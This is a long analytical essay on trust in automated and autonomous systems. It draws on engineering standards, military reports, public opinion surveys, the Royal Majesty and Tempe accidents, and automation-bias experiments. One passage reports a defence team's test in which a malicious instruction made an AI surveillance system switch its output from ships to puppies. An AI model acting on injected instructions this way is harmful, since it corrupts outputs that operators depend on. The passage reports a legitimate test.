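Cappuccio, the philosopher who argued that a washing machine only has to be reliable, reads the same history differently. In his account for UNSW Canberra, the second and third industrial revolutions were about automation, which relieved people of repetitive work. He argues that trust became important only with autonomy, because complex, intelligent behaviour is "by definition, unpredictable". He compares an autonomous car to a dog. The dog can't tell its owner what it is about to do, but she learns what to expect by living with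 it.

If he is right, the engineers who built redundant motors and calculated failure rates were pursuing reliability, and "total trust" is a misleading name for their aim. That reading fits the standards well, since their targets refer to failures and not to anyone's willingness to be vulnerable.

It fits the research on operators less well. Fitts and his colleagues were already worried in 1951 about people watching automatic machines, and Muir's experiments on trust used a simulated milk pump, which is close to a washing machine as industrial equipment goes. Her operators had to decide whether to leave the pump alone, because even a machine that follows fixed rules can fail in ways its operators do not expect.

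Cappuccio also goes too far in making unpredictability part of the definition of intelligent behaviour. Nobody can predict every small movement of a good self-steering car, but its passengers may be able to predict that it will stay on the road, which is what they care about. His comparison with the dog is helpful, though, because an owner learns what to expect of her dog by spending time with it, whereas an aviation regulator wants evidence before the first passenger boards.

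### What engineers do now

For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, in fields including defence, cars, banking and government. The interviews covered generative AI both as a tool for writing software and as a part of finished products. The researchers use "trust" to mean the grounds on which an organisation depends on a system. They found four approaches to trust, and several organisations used more than one.

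The kind of trust called engineering trust is the closest to the dependability methods. An engineering consultant who worked on underwater vehicles for energy companies said his customers wanted an operator to press one button to wake the vehicle and another to give it a mission, and the vehicle to then do the job and come back. He told them that this vision had to become about 250 separate parts, and that his team had to take every one seriously.

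The consultant also described engineers giving a vehicle worth $5 million more autonomy without repeating the controlled tests. In a controlled environment, the vehicle went off course after its third obstacle and triggered its emergency shutdown. He blamed the skipped tests, not the idea of autonomy.

An architect of driver-assistance software was working towards a target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, the same number as the strictest hardware target in ISO 26262. He said that, except for very limited uses, the industry lacked the tools and methods to make a proper case that such systems were safe. "We don't have trustworthiness at all, actually", he said. He thought the methods were two to four steps behind what companies were already putting on the road. He planned to collect evidence across the next four or five software releases, because no single release would be in use long enough to provide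 enough evidence. He was also helping to write ISO PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles.

This is one architect's opinion, and the 18 interviews were not meant to represent the industry. But he had little to gain by criticizing his own field, and his complaint is specific enough for other engineers to check.

Other practitioners had moved away from proving a system correct in advance. An aviation software lead whose programs help airlines schedule crews kept measuring their results in use, an approach Bosch and colleagues call operational trust. This approach suits crew schedules, which staff can correct the next day, better than it suits steering. An architect of defence surveillance systems used statistical trust. He accepted that an AI system's wording would vary as long as the facts were right, and thought engineers should stop defining success as all or nothing.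 When his own team tested the system with a malicious instruction, its output switched from ships to puppies, and the only remedy he could offer was a full reset that erased everything it had learned.

The remaining approach, containment, resembles the security engineers' wish to have few trusted parts. A manager of a government's digital services had a rule that a language model must never receive citizens' real personal data. His team masks the data first, so the model can't leak the real data. This reduces how much depends on the model without making it more trustworthy.

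Bosch and a colleague had earlier published a five-level ladder for software engineering with AI. After the interviews, the group replaced it with separate scales for things such as the AI's authority, the quality of the checks and human oversight, and stated that a higher level is not necessarily better. They still describe AI that works across whole systems and organisations as the destination their interviews consistently pointed towards.

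Nearly all the practitioners still had a person review what the AI did. The underwater consultant expected to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew. None of the 18 described an organisation where people already set only the goals and limits and left the AI to work with little supervision.

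## Was users' lack of trust treated as the obstacle, and did engineers really want total trust?

The consultant who planned to "incrementally release the human" was waiting for confidence in his underwater vehicle to grow. That could happen because the vehicle got better, because its operators got used to it, or because somebody persuaded them. In the 2010s, several groups that wanted autonomous machines to be used more widely began to describe people's low confidence as a problem in its own right.

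### Low trust as the barrier

The clearest examples come from the US military. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, concluded that the military was using too little autonomy. It blamed poor design, badly coordinated research and rushed deployment, as well as operators' lack of trust that an unmanned system would do what it was supposed to do. Its recommendations included training that would "explicitly build trust in autonomous systems".

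The board reported problems that gave operators good reason to doubt unmanned systems. In their hurry to send the systems to war, the services had skipped formal testing, and troops often first learned to use them in combat. Units needed extra staff to work around the machines' limitations. But the board also thought that some functions, such as automatic landing and flying back to base when communications fail, were proven and underused. An operator who insisted on landing a drone by hand may well have trusted it too little, and would then have benefited from training that increased trust. The same training would not have helped an operator who doubted an untested function, because that doubt was probably justified.

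By the Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), trust had become a central theme. The board called trust "core" to wider adoption, but this time paired it with trustworthiness. It said designers should make a system reliable and let people see whether the system, once in use, was still working within its limits.

Three years later DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced an air combat programme called ACE. According to Defense One (2019), DARPA promised methods to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict human trust" in the software's performance in combat. Calibrating trust means increasing it only if pilots trust the software too little. If they trust it too much, calibration means reducing their trust, which the quoted aims don't mention.

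The academic researchers Abbass, Leu and Merrick made a stronger claim in *A Review of Theoretical and Practical Challenges of Trusted Autonomy in Big Data* (2016). They observed that hardly any existing machine was fully autonomous, and conjectured that the main obstacle was lack of trust. They wanted a field called trusted autonomy to remove it, partly by building machines that could judge how far to trust their human operators. Another possible explanation is that the machines could not yet do the work. To find out which is right, you would need to give people a machine that does the work well and see whether they still refuse it.

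Some of the research on low trust supports the rival explanation, that the obstacle was the robots themselves. *A Survey on Trust in Autonomous Systems*, by Shahrdar, Menezes and Nojoumian, starts from the finding that people have little trust in such systems. It also describes a study in which rugged commercial robots in field conditions ran for an average of 12.26 hours between failures and were available only 37 percent of the time, so people who distrusted those robots had understood them correctly. The survey also discusses Stormont, who traced low trust in robots to poor reliability and unpredictable behaviour.

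The same difficulty appears in *Trusted Partners* (2021), a study by Konaev, Huang and Chahal from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They wrote that soldiers "will need to trust these intelligent machines" if the military is to benefit from them, and that a "trust gap" may have to be closed before deployment. They also judged that most machine-learning systems of the time were not ready for deployment. If so, a soldier had good reason to hesitate to use one. Konaev and her colleagues recognised this, since they also treated excessive trust as a danger and wanted trust to match what a machine can do.

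### What people say about driverless cars

Opinion surveys seem to show the same barrier among the public. *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults from 17 to 23 February 2026. Pew asked how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car. Seven percent said extremely or very comfortable, 16 percent said somewhat comfortable, and 71 percent said not too or not at all comfortable.

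Four in ten people who had ridden in a self-driving vehicle said they would be extremely or very comfortable in one, compared with 5 percent of people who had never tried it. The riders were probably more comfortable to begin with, since people who hate the idea don't take the ride, so the gap doesn't show that riding reduces distrust. There were also only about 250 riders, if they made up 5 percent of the sample. A fairer test would offer rides to people chosen at random and compare them afterwards with people who got no offer.

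Comfort is a feeling, so Pew's question is closer to what Lee and See meant by trust than to a willingness to be vulnerable. In August 2025, YouGov instead asked 1,002 American adults which taxi they would choose if cost and convenience were equal. One with a human driver was the choice of 78 percent, and 9 percent chose a driverless one. We can't tell from this how many would refuse the driverless taxi if it were cheaper or the only one available, though 53 percent said they would not be comfortable in one under any circumstances.

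UC San Diego's *Americans Don't Just Fear Driverless Cars Will Crash* describes an analysis, published in 2026, of answers that 4,631 American adults gave Pew between 1 and 7 November 2021. More than 62 percent said they probably or definitely would not want to ride in a driverless vehicle. Comparing this with the 71 percent from 2026 doesn't show that distrust has grown, because one question was about wanting to ride and the other about comfort.

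The analysis is more useful for what it shows about people's other worries. About 85 percent expected ride-hailing and delivery drivers to lose their jobs to driverless cars, and more than 46 percent expected the cars to widen the gap between rich and poor. Behram Wali, who led the study, argues that better technology alone won't persuade these people, and calls for retraining and stronger social safety nets.

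He is right that not everyone who refuses to ride distrusts the car. A woman whose brother drives a taxi might believe that driverless cars drive perfectly and still not want to ride in one, because they threaten his job. It is less clear how many people stay away because of such worries. In the same data, people with more education and income were more willing to ride, and also more likely to think the cars would worsen inequality.

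These surveys also can't show that people trust driverless cars too little. To know that, we would have to compare their answers with how safe the cars are. Someone who has never seen a driverless car and knows nothing about their safety record may reasonably tell a pollster that they don't trust one.

### "No trust-no use"

In *Rethinking Trust in Social Robotics*, Carli and Najjar (2021) use the term "no trust-no use" for the approach that treats distrust as the thing to fix. They study social robots, some of which work directly with old people, children or disabled people. The approach holds that trust is the main way to get people to adopt robots. On this view, the designer's task is to raise a patient's trust in a care robot, because she will then cooperate with it and her cooperation lets it do its job.

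Carli and Najjar object that this approach focuses on increasing confidence and neglects the side-effects. A patient might give the robot tasks far beyond its abilities, or come to think of it as more than an object. They mention robots designed to hesitate before a task because people accept humanlike behaviour more readily. In other research, people found a robot more competent and trustworthy when it talked to itself while it worked.

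If the robot says aloud that it can't find the blue cup, and it really can't, the patient learns something useful about what it is doing. But if a designer scripted such remarks to make an ordinary program sound thoughtful, they are a trick, and the patient trusts the robot more for no good reason.

They call the approach dominant, but their evidence is a handful of examples, with no count of how many papers or projects took it. Two of the works they cite count against the claim, since Lee and See's review is subtitled "Designing for appropriate reliance" and a 2018 article by Wagner, Borenstein and Howard is about overtrust in robots. So they show that the approach existed, and perhaps that it was common in social robotics, but not that it dominated research on people and machines.

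"No trust, no use" is also false as a statement of fact. The operators whose employers required them to use automation they distrusted used it anyway, at least until they found ways to disable it. The slogan works better as a prediction about people who can choose not to use a system, like the customers for a household robot.

Carli and Najjar would rather find the *minimum* level of trust that a robot needs to work well, and spend the remaining effort on making the robot trustworthy. They also say that anyone who mainly tries to increase a state of mind, such as trust, is implicitly manipulating people. This goes too far, because an operator who sees an accurate record of a machine's performance may trust it more without being manipulated.

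They were writing while the European Union was making policy on AI. The European Commission had called for a human-centred approach in 2018. An expert group it set up wanted people to trust the technology itself, which Ryan objected to. In April 2021 the Commission proposed a law, the AI Act. Asking citizens to trust AI is a different policy from regulating the companies that make it, since only regulation requires anyone to build a better system. European officials were pursuing both, which shows that they wanted trust, but not that they thought distrust was the main thing holding AI back.

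### Who gains when only the trust goes up

Several studies that Shahrdar and colleagues summarise show trust changing while the machine's ability stays the same. In Stormont's simulation of a dangerous fire, firefighters who had not trusted their robots came to rely on them as the mission went on and the firefighters grew tired. In a flight simulator experiment by Parasuraman and Miller, the automation's manners, such as whether it interrupted people or seemed impatient, affected how much they trusted it.

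In a third study, people in China, Germany and Korea interacted with a robot and reacted to it differently. Shahrdar and colleagues suggest that producers could use such results to fit robots to each region and so "improve trust and demand". The extra demand benefits the producer, but it benefits customers only if the robot was better than they had thought.

A manufacturer may also profit from trust after the sale. In Scientific American's *The Air Force Wants You to Trust Robots* (2015), the philosopher Peter Asaro gave the example of a cleaning robot that recommends a particular stain remover after you spill wine on the carpet. That may be the best product, or the robot's manufacturer may have a commercial agreement with the company that makes it. Such an agreement is worth more to both companies the more you trust the robot.

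Employers and commanders gain time and staff when users trust autonomous systems. The Defense Science Board hoped in 2012 that one person would be able to operate several unmanned vehicles, which is easier if that person doesn't feel they have to watch each one closely. In Brookings' *Trust but verify*, a researcher who surveyed senior American officers warned that distrust can make military technology underdeliver, for example by prolonging the approval of targets. Some of that delay may be wasted, but some may come from an officer rechecking the target, which is the purpose of requiring approval.

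Users who start out too wary of a system can gain from trusting it more, even if the system doesn't improve. For example, an operator who lands every drone by hand would be better off trusting a landing system that works.

Over-trust in an automated system may harm people who had no say in how much it was trusted. In the 2003 Iraq War, operators of the highly automated Patriot missile system deferred to it when it mistook friendly aircraft for enemy missiles, and three airmen died in two incidents. Konaev and colleagues report that the US Army's air defence culture at the time "encouraged a posture of over-trust in technology", which training reinforced.

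### Did anyone want total trust?

The military and academic authors who called distrust a barrier wanted more trust, but none of them asked people to trust machines without limit. To show that total trust was an aim, we need evidence that someone wanted people to stop checking the machines.

There is some evidence that people wanted machines that could be left alone, including the automated motorways that General Motors imagined in 1939, Mindell's cases and the wishes of the underwater consultant's customers. The Defense Science Board complained in 2012 that the military's developers had treated "levels of autonomy" as a roadmap, which drew their attention to the machine and away from the people working with it. All of this concerns machines that would be reliable enough to be left alone. The Patriot culture is the best evidence of an organisation that encouraged people to *feel* able to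 leave a machine alone, but investigators described a habit that had grown up in the Army, not an announced goal.

There is stronger evidence that engineers did not want users to feel total trust than that they did not want to build a machine that deserved it. Muir was writing about calibrated trust in 1987. According to Shahrdar and colleagues, she advised designers to give users a trial period with a decision aid, show them its record, and keep looking for the causes of poorly calibrated trust. Lee and See made appropriate reliance their goal in 2004. In 2015 an Air Force spokesman said, in an article that Scientific American republished, that his service's research was about "appropriate" trust and not simply "more" of it.

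The spokesman's account didn't match the Air Force's own notice for a research contract worth an estimated $7.5 million. In the notice, the Air Force proposed to take the "socio-emotional elements" of trust in human teams and "inject them into human-robot teams". Noel Sharkey, a professor of robotics at the University of Sheffield, disagreed with this aim and told the reporters that "people need to trust machines less".

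Engineers who write about dependability assume that parts will fail, which is why they fit a second steering motor. The Defense Science Board took a similar view of whole systems. In 2012 it wrote that people supervise all autonomous systems "at some level". In 2016 it expected something to go wrong "sooner or later" and wanted people or other machines to be able to step in.

The board had also encountered doubts about treating trust as a single quantity. It cited *Trust in Automation*, a 2013 article by Hoffman, Johnson, Bradshaw and Underbrink, for its statement that trust is "complex and multidimensional". Johnson and Bradshaw also helped write the work that the board cited on making machines observable, predictable and directable. If trust has several dimensions, an order to increase it is incomplete unless it specifies which ones. A pilot might need more trust in a drone's navigation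 and less in its ability to tell a tank from a bus.

Even the literature on trusted autonomy ruled out total trust. Abbass and colleagues accepted that nobody can guarantee perfect reliability, privacy, security or safety, however much they spend. They also describe an early mathematical model by Marsh, in which one software agent's trust in another, *T*, satisfies −1 ≤ *T* < 1. A value of −1 means total distrust, and 0 means no trust either way, perhaps because the agent knows too little. Marsh excluded 1, which would mean blind trust, because he thought an agent that trusted blindly would no longer be reasoning about its situation, and so would not be trusting at all. The model still allows 0.999, so it excludes blind trust by definition but doesn't define how much trust is too much.

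Konaev and colleagues found that few US military research programmes on autonomy or AI studied trust directly. Most tried to "build trust into the system" by making it more reliable or better at explaining itself. This counts against the idea of a campaign to raise trust, because most of the effort went into the machine, even when people called the problem one of trust.

### What each profession said and what it rewarded

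A profession can sincerely want one thing while its methods push it towards another.

| Profession | What it said it wanted | What its methods tended to reward |
|---|---|---|
| Human-factors researchers | Trust that fits the machine | A higher score on a trust questionnaire |
| Safety engineers | Systems that stay safe when parts fail | Low failure rates, and an alert driver as a backup |
| Developers of military autonomy | More capable unmanned systems | Functions that the machine performs by itself |
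| Military leaders | Wider use of autonomy, under human supervision | Fast deployment and fewer staff |

The gap was widest among human-factors researchers. A questionnaire measures how much people trust a machine, but not how much they should. If a new display raises the average score from 4 to 6 out of 7, that looks like progress, even though the machine's performance may have justified only a 4. Researchers can avoid this problem by varying how well the machine works and checking whether trust changes with it, as Muir and Moray did with their faulty pumps. Nobody seems to have counted how many studies do this.

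Safety engineers working on cars had an incentive, at least on paper, not to aim for total trust. Under ISO 26262, a fault that an alert driver could easily correct may get a less strict safety target, so a company has a reason to keep the driver responsible for watching. But the less strict target doesn't ensure that the driver stays alert, and the company can assume she is paying attention in its safety analysis while advertising a relaxing drive.

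The military's incentives came from the wars it was fighting. Commanders needed unmanned systems quickly, to find roadside bombs and keep watch from the air, so getting a drone within a year helped them more than having developers spend that year working out how far operators should trust it.

### How far the claim holds

The claim that engineers have sought total trust for decades is true of some engineers, in one sense of the term. Since at least the 1930s, some builders of vehicles and robots have wanted machines that could do the whole job and were reliable enough to run unsupervised. The best sources for this, Mindell and the Defense Science Board, were both criticising that aim, so they may have overstated how common it was. It was never the aim of engineering in general, and Mindell's own cases often ended with people back in the system.

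The claim is much weaker if it means that engineers aimed to make people *feel* able to stop checking. The statements that low trust was limiting the use of machines date mostly from the 2010s and early 2020s, and many come from the American military or its advisers. Most of the same authors also warned against too much trust. By then, human-factors researchers had been arguing for calibrated trust for more than twenty years.

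It would take different evidence to show that engineers wanted people to stop checking machines, whether or not the machines deserved trust. The best evidence would be the internal records of the programmes that promised to increase trust. The charge would be fair if those programmes counted every rise in trust as a success, even when the machine kept failing. It would be unfair if some of them found that users trusted a machine too much, worked to lower that trust, and reported the drop as a good result.

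## What happens when people stop checking a system?

People have often stopped checking machines that still needed checking. The best-known explanation is in *Ironies of Automation* by Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London. The paper is mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft.

### Why it is hard to watch a good machine

Bainbridge's argument begins with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and so automates as much of their work as possible. The designer can automate only what he knows how to specify, which leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of other tasks. Usually the operator has to watch for failures and take over when one happens, and Bainbridge thought automation made people worse at both.

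Watching an automated system is hard because little happens. Citing vigilance experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective attention to an uneventful display for more than about half an hour. The designer can add an alarm, but somebody then has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve the problem either, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are."

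Even an alert operator may be unable to tell whether the machine is right. A computer can weigh more factors than she can, and faster, so she can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But the company may have bought the computer because her judgement wasn't good enough. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a tank leaks slowly, the controller may pump harder and keep the level steady until the pump reaches its limit.

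Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly in a few actions, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. After years of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner, and she has to take over just when the plant is behaving strangely.

To take over from an automated system, an operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over because of an alarm may have to act before she has that knowledge.

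Bainbridge expected the problem to get worse, because the first people to monitor automated plants had once run them by hand, and later operators would lack that experience. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" is a short argument built on other people's research, and some of its claims are too strong. Vigilance experiments show that people miss more signals as time passes, but they don't support her claim that watching becomes impossible after half an hour. She wanted a reliable automatic response for failures that unfold within seconds, so she wasn't arguing for less automation in every case. If engineers couldn't provide that response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant. For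 slower processes, she suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift or practise on a simulator.

### The Royal Majesty

At noon on 9 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston. It ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket Island, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). None of the 1,509 people on board were hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

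The ship's autopilot followed a programmed route, using positions from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes into the voyage, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading. The autopilot did not detect the switch, and it no longer corrected for the wind and current, which pushed the ship west for more than a day.

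The receiver signaled the change with one second of chirps. It then showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the main console. The officers knew what the letters meant, but all testified that they had not seen them. Yet they had apparently been reading positions from that screen every hour and plotting them on a chart, much as Bainbridge's operators wrote down numbers without noticing them.

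So the officers were still making some checks. The master also visited or telephoned the bridge several times during a watch. But most of these checks depended on the same faulty source. The hourly plots and the ship's position on the radar map both came from the GPS receiver, so they were bound to agree.

The alarm for bad positions had a similar weakness. It was set to sound when the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the position the autopilot calculated by dead reckoning. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same speed and compass data, the two positions matched and the alarm stayed silent.

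The crew could have caught the error with either of two independent instruments. The ship had a Loran-C receiver, which finds positions from radio stations on land, and it showed the correct position when the ship ran aground. Two officers said they had compared it with the GPS during the voyage, but the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two. The depth alarm, normally set to sound at 3 metres of water under the keel, was still at its harbour setting of zero. At the usual setting, it might have warned the crew as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

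The officers also missed evidence outside the ship. At about 6.45 on the second evening, the chief officer saw an object on the radar where he expected the first buoy of the Boston shipping lanes. It was probably another buoy, marking a wreck about 17 miles west of the lanes. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye, and he thought the GPS made a visual check unnecessary.

The second officer took over at 8 pm. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, and later blue and white water straight ahead. He acknowledged the reports but did nothing about them. He never saw the next buoy in the lanes but told the master he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track."

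The officers had some reason to believe the GPS position. The GPS had been reliable for about three and a half years, and its earlier failures had been obvious because the radar map jumped and the position alarm usually sounded. They had probably come to expect clear signs whenever the data was bad. By the standard Mayer and colleagues took from Luhmann, the officers had confidence in the GPS rather than trust, since they don't seem to have considered that it might fail without such signs.

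At about 10.20 pm, the ship swerved and the second officer switched to manual steering. The master ran to the bridge, turned on a second radar and saw that Nantucket was less than 10 miles away. He checked the chart and ordered a hard right turn, but the ship ran aground before the helmsman could respond. The master had been at sea for 32 years and quickly worked out what to do, but he first had to find out where the ship was. The accident illustrates Bainbridge's point about current knowledge, and doesn't show that he had lost any skill.

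The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, but also the company's training and the design of the equipment. The second officer had learned the system in three weeks on the job, without a formal course or an exam. The GPS receiver marked its positions as invalid, but STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had not programmed it to read that mark. The two manufacturers had made different assumptions about how a receiver would report a failure.

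STN Atlas had also foreseen that a navigator could lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly. It wrote in its manual that the next stage of development should be to automate the supervision too. This is unusually direct evidence of the engineering aim of total trust, meaning a machine that needs no human checking.

The accident doesn't show that this aim was wrong. According to the NTSB, it might not have happened if the autopilot had compared the GPS with the Loran-C and sounded an alarm when they disagreed. A computer could have made that comparison every second, without the boredom a person would feel, but only if an engineer had thought to include it.

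### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system, and one operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The NTSB's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a detailed timeline.

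| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
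| 1.2 | Recognises a likely collision but holds off braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

The system had tracked the woman for more than five seconds without predicting where she was going. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the history of her movements. It also could not classify anyone crossing away from a crosswalk as a pedestrian.

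Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The system gave no warning when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision, not to soften an unavoidable one. The engineers relied mainly on the operator to handle emergencies, which left her with the job they could not yet automate, the kind of arrangement Bainbridge had described.

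Video showed that the operator looked towards the bottom of the console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look down, during her first lap of the route, lasted 26.5 seconds. Records showed she was streaming a television show on her phone, although she told investigators she had been looking at the system's tablet just before the crash. Before the crash she looked down for five seconds, in which time a car at 45 mph travels about 100 metres.

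It is less clear what she believed about the car. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system had alerted her that it was disengaging, and three seconds later she had taken control. Experiences like this may have led her to expect a warning whenever she needed to take over. But she may also have been bored, or have cared more about the show than about her job. The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", but the term describes her behaviour better than it explains the cause.

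The investigators concluded that the operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the force of the impact if she had been watching. They named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber's poor safety culture and, in part, the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

Uber had previously put two operators in each car but had reduced this to one, and it relied on that person to check the car. It could review video of its operators afterwards but rarely did.

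Uber had also removed a check that did not depend on the operator's attention. Volvo's emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because both companies thought the two systems were incompatible. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo ran the simulations itself and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse.

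### What accident reports leave out

Accident reports leave out the trips that ended safely. If officers on hundreds of other ships trusted the GPS just as much and arrived safely, we can learn little from the Royal Majesty about how dangerous its officers' behaviour was. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. We don't know how often their operators looked away, or how often an attentive operator prevented an accident.

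Accident reports also don't show what would have happened without automation. The NTSB notes that DNV, a body that sets technical standards for ships, began working on bridge design in the early 1970s because human error caused so many groundings and collisions. Some automated bridges may have prevented more accidents than they caused, even if their officers paid less attention.

Investigators also know the outcome, so they can easily identify the moments when somebody should have acted. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects to the broader habit of treating variation in human performance as a liability, and argues that the usual safety measures would seldom work without that variation. Operators show the same flexibility whether their departure from procedure rescues a plant or causes an accident, but the rescue may go unrecorded.

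These are good reasons not to estimate rates from accidents, but one accident can still prove that a kind of failure is possible. The crew of the Royal Majesty checked the ship's position every hour for more than a day and learned nothing, because each check repeated the original error. To find out whether automation causes people to miss things, researchers need to compare people who have it with people who don't.

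### Missing failures and following bad advice

In the best-known experiment on missed failures, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked people in a simple flight simulation to keep a marker on target, manage fuel and watch gauges for faults. A program dealt with most of the gauge faults, and participants had to step in when it missed one.

For some participants, the program caught a constant share of the faults, either 87.5 percent or 56.25 percent. For others, it alternated between those two rates every 10 minutes. Participants whose program varied detected 82 percent of the faults the program missed, while those whose program was constant detected only 33 percent. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

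When people had only the gauges to watch, though, they detected failures very efficiently, no matter how reliable the program was. This counts against Bainbridge's claim that monitoring is humanly impossible. The participants could monitor the gauges well, but stopped doing so when they had other tasks. But the experiment doesn't show how people would cope with very rare failures. There were 16 faults every 10 minutes, and even the better program missed two of them, while the Royal Majesty's GPS had been reliable for years.

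In 2000, Neville Moray, who had run the milk plant experiments with Muir, and Toshiyuki Inagaki further objected that missing a failure does not prove that somebody watched too little. Suppose each fault is visible for 10 seconds and an operator looks at the gauges every 30 seconds. She will catch about a third of the faults, but looking more often might make her neglect something more important. To call her complacent, we would need to know how often she *should* look, which depends on the benefits and drawbacks of checking.

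This is a strong objection to the word "complacency", which sounds like a criticism of the operator, but a weaker one to the practical warning. A company that relies on an operator to catch a failure still has a problem if she will miss it because she is using her time sensibly. The objection also doesn't excuse the operator in Tempe, whose job was to watch the road and who had no competing duty when she watched a television show instead.

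People may also follow a machine's advice when better evidence is available. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published *Does automation bias decision-making?*, which describes an experiment with students in a simulated flight task. Some students had only their instruments, while others also had an automated aid that reported events and recommended actions. The researchers told the students with the aid that it was very reliable but not perfect, and that the instruments were always right.

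When the aid failed to mention an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, while students without an aid responded correctly to the same events 97 percent of the time. Researchers call it an omission error when a person misses an event because the aid didn't mention it. The aid also sometimes recommended the wrong action, and students followed about 65 percent of these recommendations even though the instruments contradicted them. Following a wrong recommendation is a commission error, and the term "automation bias" covers both kinds of error.

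Students in the comparison group, who didn't have the aid, read the instruments almost perfectly, so the instruments weren't too hard to read. The aid therefore made people worse at noticing the events it missed. Whether it left them worse off overall also depends on how much it helped when it was right.

Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech staged an apparent fire in an experiment published in 2016, *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*. A robot first guided each participant to a meeting room, making obvious mistakes on the way for half of them. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. Participants could leave by the door they had come in through or follow the robot towards another exit.

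All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had just seen it make mistakes. In a small follow-up, the robot pointed towards a dark room partly blocked by furniture, and only two of six people left the way they had come in.

Of the three experiments, this one comes closest to testing a willingness to be vulnerable. But the 26 were not clearly wrong to follow the robot, since it was leading them to a real exit. They may have assumed that the building's managers had put it there for emergencies, or that a university would not let an experiment hurt them. The experiment also had no group with a human guide or a simple sign, so we can't tell whether people trusted the robot in particular or would have followed any apparent authority. The dark room is better evidence of overtrust, but six people are too few to show how common it is.

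*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of such research, concludes that complacency affects both novices and experts and that simple practice does not overcome it. It also found that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, which can affect teams as well as individuals. If so, a second operator in the Tempe car might have helped less than a simple calculation would suggest, because each operator could have relied on the system or on the other person.

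Experiments like these can show that changing the automation changes what people notice, and can test whether a different display or an extra task strengthens or weakens the effect. We can't use them to estimate how many ships or cars are at risk, because the experimenters choose how often the machine fails and participants usually have only minutes or hours to get used to it.

Short experiments also can't test Bainbridge's prediction that skills fade over years. A 2025 study of four Polish endoscopy centres by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues gives some evidence for it. The researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after the centres introduced AI to help find polyps. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something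 else, such as a change in the patients, could explain some of the fall.

### Does the pattern hold for language models?

A language model poses a different problem for its operator than a pump or a GPS receiver does. It can answer almost any question, and a wrong answer may be as fluent as a right one. The operator may also have no gauge to check the answer against.

In a trial posted in 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors in Pakistan would notice bad advice from a language model. The 44 doctors, all trained in using AI, each worked through six cases with the model's recommendations available. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. These doctors scored an average of 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the doctors whose recommendations contained no planted errors.

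So people also tend to follow wrong advice from language models, even when they are trained professionals who are free to ignore it. But this trial lacked the most useful part of Skitka's design, a group working without any aid. It shows that bad advice made doctors perform worse than good advice did, but not whether they would have done better without the model.

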